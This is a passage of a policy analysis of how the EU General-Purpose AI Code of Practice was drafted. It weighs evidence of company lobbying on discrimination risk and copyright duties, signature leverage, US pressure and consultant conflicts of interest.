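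In August 2025 the Commission replied to the French Senate that the Code was a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders and that the independent experts had carefully analysed everyone's comments (European Commission, 2025). It had also passed the Senate's opinion to the experts before they finished the text. The Commission acknowledged the Senate's concern about the drafting process, but it defended the content of the training-data template without explaining why stakeholders had seen only fragments of it. It also did not mention the provider workshops, though the Senate had not asked about them.

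### What the chairs said

In the introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described the process as a collaborative effort by hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society, and called the feedback "insightful and instructive". They also wrote that they drew on the expertise of "providers and Working Group members", which suggests that they saw providers as a source of advice separate from the Working Group members.

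Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on governance, responded to the MEPs' letter of 25 March by telling Fortune (2025) that the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders further" as they wrote the final version. The letter was about the content of the draft, and she did not say who had met the chairs or how often.

Peukert came closer to answering the complaint about access by keeping his own public diary of his meetings on the copyright rules, with the date, participants and topics of each. According to Goethe University, both AI providers and other stakeholders asked the drafters for bilateral meetings, and the AI Office encouraged such meetings. Peukert kept the diary because he saw a risk of undue influence and damage to his reputation.

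The bilateral meetings are the best evidence for Regnier's claim about equal channels, because any participant could request one. But organisations with enough staff to prepare for extra meetings still benefit more from an open invitation. The university's article does not explain the missing minutes, the participant list or the late workshop for civil society. Peukert's diary covers only his own meetings.

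According to the same article, the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated" and no draft appeared without prior coordination with the Commission's hierarchy. If so, meeting Commission officials, as Google did in January 2025, could have mattered as much as attending a workshop with the chairs, though the complaints about workshops largely overlook this channel.

Chatham House called on the AI Office to work with the drafters on a public report about the process, including which meetings should be open and which closed. The chairs would need the Office's written permission to contribute much to it, because they signed a confidentiality declaration that otherwise bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030.

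## Whether company influence changed the text

Because the chairs must keep the details of the drafting confidential, outsiders have to infer influence by comparing what companies asked for with what changed between drafts. A match doesn't prove influence, because other participants may have made the same request or the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. It is stronger evidence if the request was specific, other participants opposed it and the chairs' stated reasons don't explain the change. The comparison should also include failed requests, because counting only successful ones would overstate the companies' influence.

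### Discrimination becomes an optional risk

The second draft divided the risks of the most capable models into a mandatory list and an optional one. Providers had to assess and mitigate the risks on the mandatory list, which included loss of human oversight and large-scale, illegal discrimination. In confidential papers seen by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional list. The third draft listed it as an optional risk.

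This is a close match on a narrow point, and the chairs had already created the optional list themselves. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's draft. The companies also sent these papers to member states, so any effect may have come through governments rather than the provider workshops.

Google used that route repeatedly in Germany. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), Google's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists six papers on the Code that the company sent to ministries and members of parliament. It sent a 102-page paper on 15 January 2025, the day written comments on the second draft closed. It sent four more on 17 and 25 February, when no comment round was open and the chairs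 had not yet published the third draft. NGOs could also write to ministries, but their small teams made that harder.

Under the third draft, a provider had to deal with discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. In the civil society letter that CDT published, the signatories pointed out that, as a result, external evaluators would examine only the risks that the provider itself had identified. They also responded to three reasons that the drafters and others had given for making it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights.

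The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The NGOs replied that only one of the cited frameworks aimed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the chairs took existing frameworks as their model, companies influenced the list of risks without having to lobby. A study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, summarised in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, found more broadly that EU policy gives large technology companies a growing role in implementing the rules meant to govern them.

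Another argument was that risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, so the businesses that build those products should address those risks. The NGOs answered that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, regardless of other businesses' duties, and that training choices affect rights too. Companies had argued for limiting the Code to the model itself. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German register, called for the Code to cover only practices that providers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer".

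The third reason was that, under the Act, a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities. The MEPs who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading in their letter of 25 March. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for which models fall under the stricter rules with the list of risks providers must assess. They argued that once a model meets the test, its provider must also assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

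The chairs had a better legal case than the MEPs acknowledged. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the MEPs quoted only later parts of that definition. But the definition doesn't explain why the chairs' reading changed when it did, because it was the same in December 2024, when they put discrimination on the mandatory list. Their reading changed over the next three months, whether because of company lobbying, other comments or political pressure.

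The final Code names four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but providers must also search for other systemic risks and consider risks to fundamental rights as they do. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticised this open-ended search on the day the Code appeared because the drafters had made it stricter. Google and Microsoft kept much of what they had asked for, because a provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, although it has to consider the question.

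### Copyright checks on third-party datasets

In Working Group 1, companies objected most to two measures in the second draft. Measure 2.3 required copyright due diligence on datasets that providers obtained from third parties, and Measure 2.4 dealt with lawful access to protected content. The unsigned lobbying paper called on the chairs to delete both, arguing that they would force providers to prove their compliance and would reverse the burden of proof. Google and Microsoft made the same objection in very similar words.

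The copyright section of the European Commission's third draft kept both measures in a weaker form. A provider using someone else's scraped dataset had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the crawler had obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may copy. The draft suggested checking the supplier's website as one way to do this. Providers did not have to verify the data or assess it work by work. The draft also replaced the general requirement to make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access with requirements to respect paywalls and similar barriers and to make reasonable efforts to avoid recognised piracy sites.

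Corporate Europe Observatory overstated one other change, reporting that a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses had become a requirement to make "reasonable efforts". The third draft still required providers to prohibit such uses in their terms, except for open-source models. The "reasonable efforts" wording applied to a separate measure against models that memorise and reproduce protected works, for which the second draft had required "best efforts".

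The copyright chairs, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, wrote in their introductory note that the third draft kept "core elements" of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form. Most of the old measures do have a successor, so the structure carried over, but simplification does not explain why the draft replaced due diligence with a request for information. The draft's recitals also call for commitments proportionate to a provider's size, which would justify a lighter duty for a start-up but not for Google.

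Rightsholders rejected the draft on 28 March 2025 in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, saying they would prefer no Code to this one. They wrote that the drafters had "largely ignored or dismissed" their comments. They argued that the weaker check on datasets risked guiding providers towards infringement. They also objected that robots.txt was the only opt-out method providers had to follow, while other methods were optional or subject to weaker commitments.

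*3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by COMMUNIA, is more useful for separating company influence from other causes. COMMUNIA, a group that defends users' rights and the public domain, welcomed the new wording on lawful access because it had warned that the old standard could conflict with EU copyright law. It also supported the weaker measure on memorised works and the exception for open-source models. At least some changes that suited companies therefore addressed concerns that a civil society group had raised with the chairs in the ordinary way.

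But COMMUNIA opposed reducing scrutiny of datasets. It criticised the draft for limiting the opt-out measures to data that providers crawl from the web. It also regretted that the third draft only encouraged providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which the second draft had required. It concluded from the weaker transparency measures that AI companies did not share its view of what the Code should make public.

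The chairs eventually deleted the due diligence measure, as the unsigned paper had proposed, and none of the five copyright measures in the final Code covers third-party datasets. This is the clearest match between a company request and the final text, because the request was specific and rightsholders had publicly demanded the opposite. Copyright law still applies to a provider that uses someone else's dataset, but the deletion removed a commitment that rightsholders could have cited in a complaint under the Code.

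Rightsholders gained stronger protections in other parts of the final text. It requires crawlers to exclude recognised piracy sites, without the qualification "reasonable efforts". It also retains the duty Andrews describes to respect paywalls, and requires technical safeguards against infringing output.

### Requests that failed

| Company request | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make large-scale, illegal discrimination optional | Made optional | Not a named risk, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
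| Delete due diligence on third-party datasets | Reduced to seeking information | Deleted |
| Delete the measure on lawful access | Replaced by narrower duties on paywalls and piracy sites | Narrower duties kept, with a stricter one on piracy sites |
| Accept looser alternatives to external evaluators, such as rewards for people who report flaws | External assessment kept | External assessment kept, with exceptions |

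The industry's reaction to the third draft fits this mixed record. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes two technology lobby groups. CCIA saw "limited progress" but still objected to the duties on copyright, transparency and external risk assessment. DOT Europe called the draft somewhat improved but complained that it kept third-party assessment, which the Act does not require. Lobbyists have a reason to keep complaining while a text can still change, but they did lose on external assessment in the final Code.

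These results show that companies did not dictate the text, but they could still have had substantial influence if they won the changes they cared about most. An unnamed non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The Code kept external evaluation but dropped the copyright duty to check third-party datasets.

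### Other explanations for the changes

Legal limits probably explain part of what happened on copyright as well as on discrimination. The chairs argued that the Code could require compliance only with opt-out methods based on an international standard. COMMUNIA disagreed because the copyright directive requires only that an opt-out be machine-readable. Even if the chairs were wrong about the law, their mistake would not be evidence of lobbying.

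Pressure from the US government is harder to assess because it grew during the drafting. In February 2025, before the third draft appeared on 11 March, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on US technology companies. The US Mission to the EU also criticised the Code in a letter, according to Euronews (2025), but news of the letter emerged only at the end of April. The letter is therefore unlikely to explain changes in the third draft, though it could have affected the final text.

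The Commission was also moving towards deregulation. At the same Paris summit, Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after criticism from Meta and Google. The chairs coordinated their drafts with the Commission, so they could have weakened the text to suit the Commission's new priorities without any company persuading them directly. But this explanation overlaps with company influence, because companies were lobbying for deregulation too.

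Ordinary written comments could also have led to the changes. If Google persuaded the chairs with a good argument in a feedback form, it influenced the Code without privileged access. The lobbying papers do not show which document or conversation, if any, persuaded the chairs.

### Signatures as leverage

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that large technology companies could weaken the text without meetings, by threatening not to sign, because some in the EU had made the companies' signatures the "currency of the Code's success". An NGO or a publisher had no comparable threat, since the Code's success did not depend on its signature.

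Other participants had reached similar conclusions. The signatories of the CDT letter feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", and COMMUNIA wrote that commitments could go only as far as providers were willing to accept. In a paper to the Swedish government, the employers' federation Business Europe called copyright the "make or break" chapter. None of them reported seeing the chairs trade a change for a signature. But the chairs did have an incentive to accommodate providers, and would have had it even if every group had had the same time with them.

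Meta's behaviour is the main problem for this argument. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reported instead that Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened not to sign without significant changes. Either way, concessions did not persuade Meta, which refused to sign the final Code. They may have mattered more to Google, which had also cast doubt on its participation but later signed.

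Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission did not have to give in, because it could adopt the Code or impose other rules without the companies' consent. They added that ignoring the Code could expose US companies to negligence claims at home. The Commission may therefore have had more bargaining power than it used. But imposing common rules without the companies' support would have conflicted with the Commission's promise to reduce burdens.

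### The consultants hired to support the drafting

Critics also alleged that providers could have influenced the Code through the consultants who supported the AI Office. The Commission gave this contract to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, all three had ties to providers:

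- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, during the drafting. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and was an Amazon Web Services partner.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities.

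Wavestone's ties are the most direct, because it earned money by helping other companies use Microsoft's Copilot. According to an earlier report, Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That may be literally true, since this work does not necessarily make Microsoft a client, but the commercial interest is similar. CEPS's membership fees are a weaker tie.

Insiders told the investigators that the consultants managed stakeholder contacts and communications, and collected questions for meetings. The consultants also reportedly reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. This last task was the most sensitive, because the chairs were short of time and a summary could determine which points they noticed. But no source reported a biased summary, and the chairs wrote the Code themselves. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera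 and CEPS did not reply.

EU budget rules require the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its ability to do the work independently, impartially and objectively. The Commission had also asked bidders to declare any conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict. He considered these ties "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a political or democratic point of view. It is not publicly known whether the consultants declared their ties or whether the Commission checked them, which Demmke considered the important questions.

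On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission had not answered their follow-up questions by then, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that the two groups accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in the rules.

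Two precedents supported the complainants. In 2020 the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about conflicts of interest before it hired the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. The European Ombudsman (2023) recorded another case, in which the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased. In both cases the contractor was to write the study itself, whereas the consortium supported independent drafters.

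The Ombudsman does not appear to have published an outcome. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes inquiries into integrity and contracts, but none of them concerns the consultants. The three AI inquiries that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho listed as ongoing in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* do not concern them either. The lack of a published decision does not show that the complaint was unfounded, because the Ombudsman can also reject complaints on procedural grounds.

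Two of her other AI cases are easy to confuse with this one. In one, a member of the European Parliament complained about gaps between the Act and the Code on energy data. Anjinho closed that inquiry in October 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory brought the other case, about the bodies that write technical standards for AI. Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
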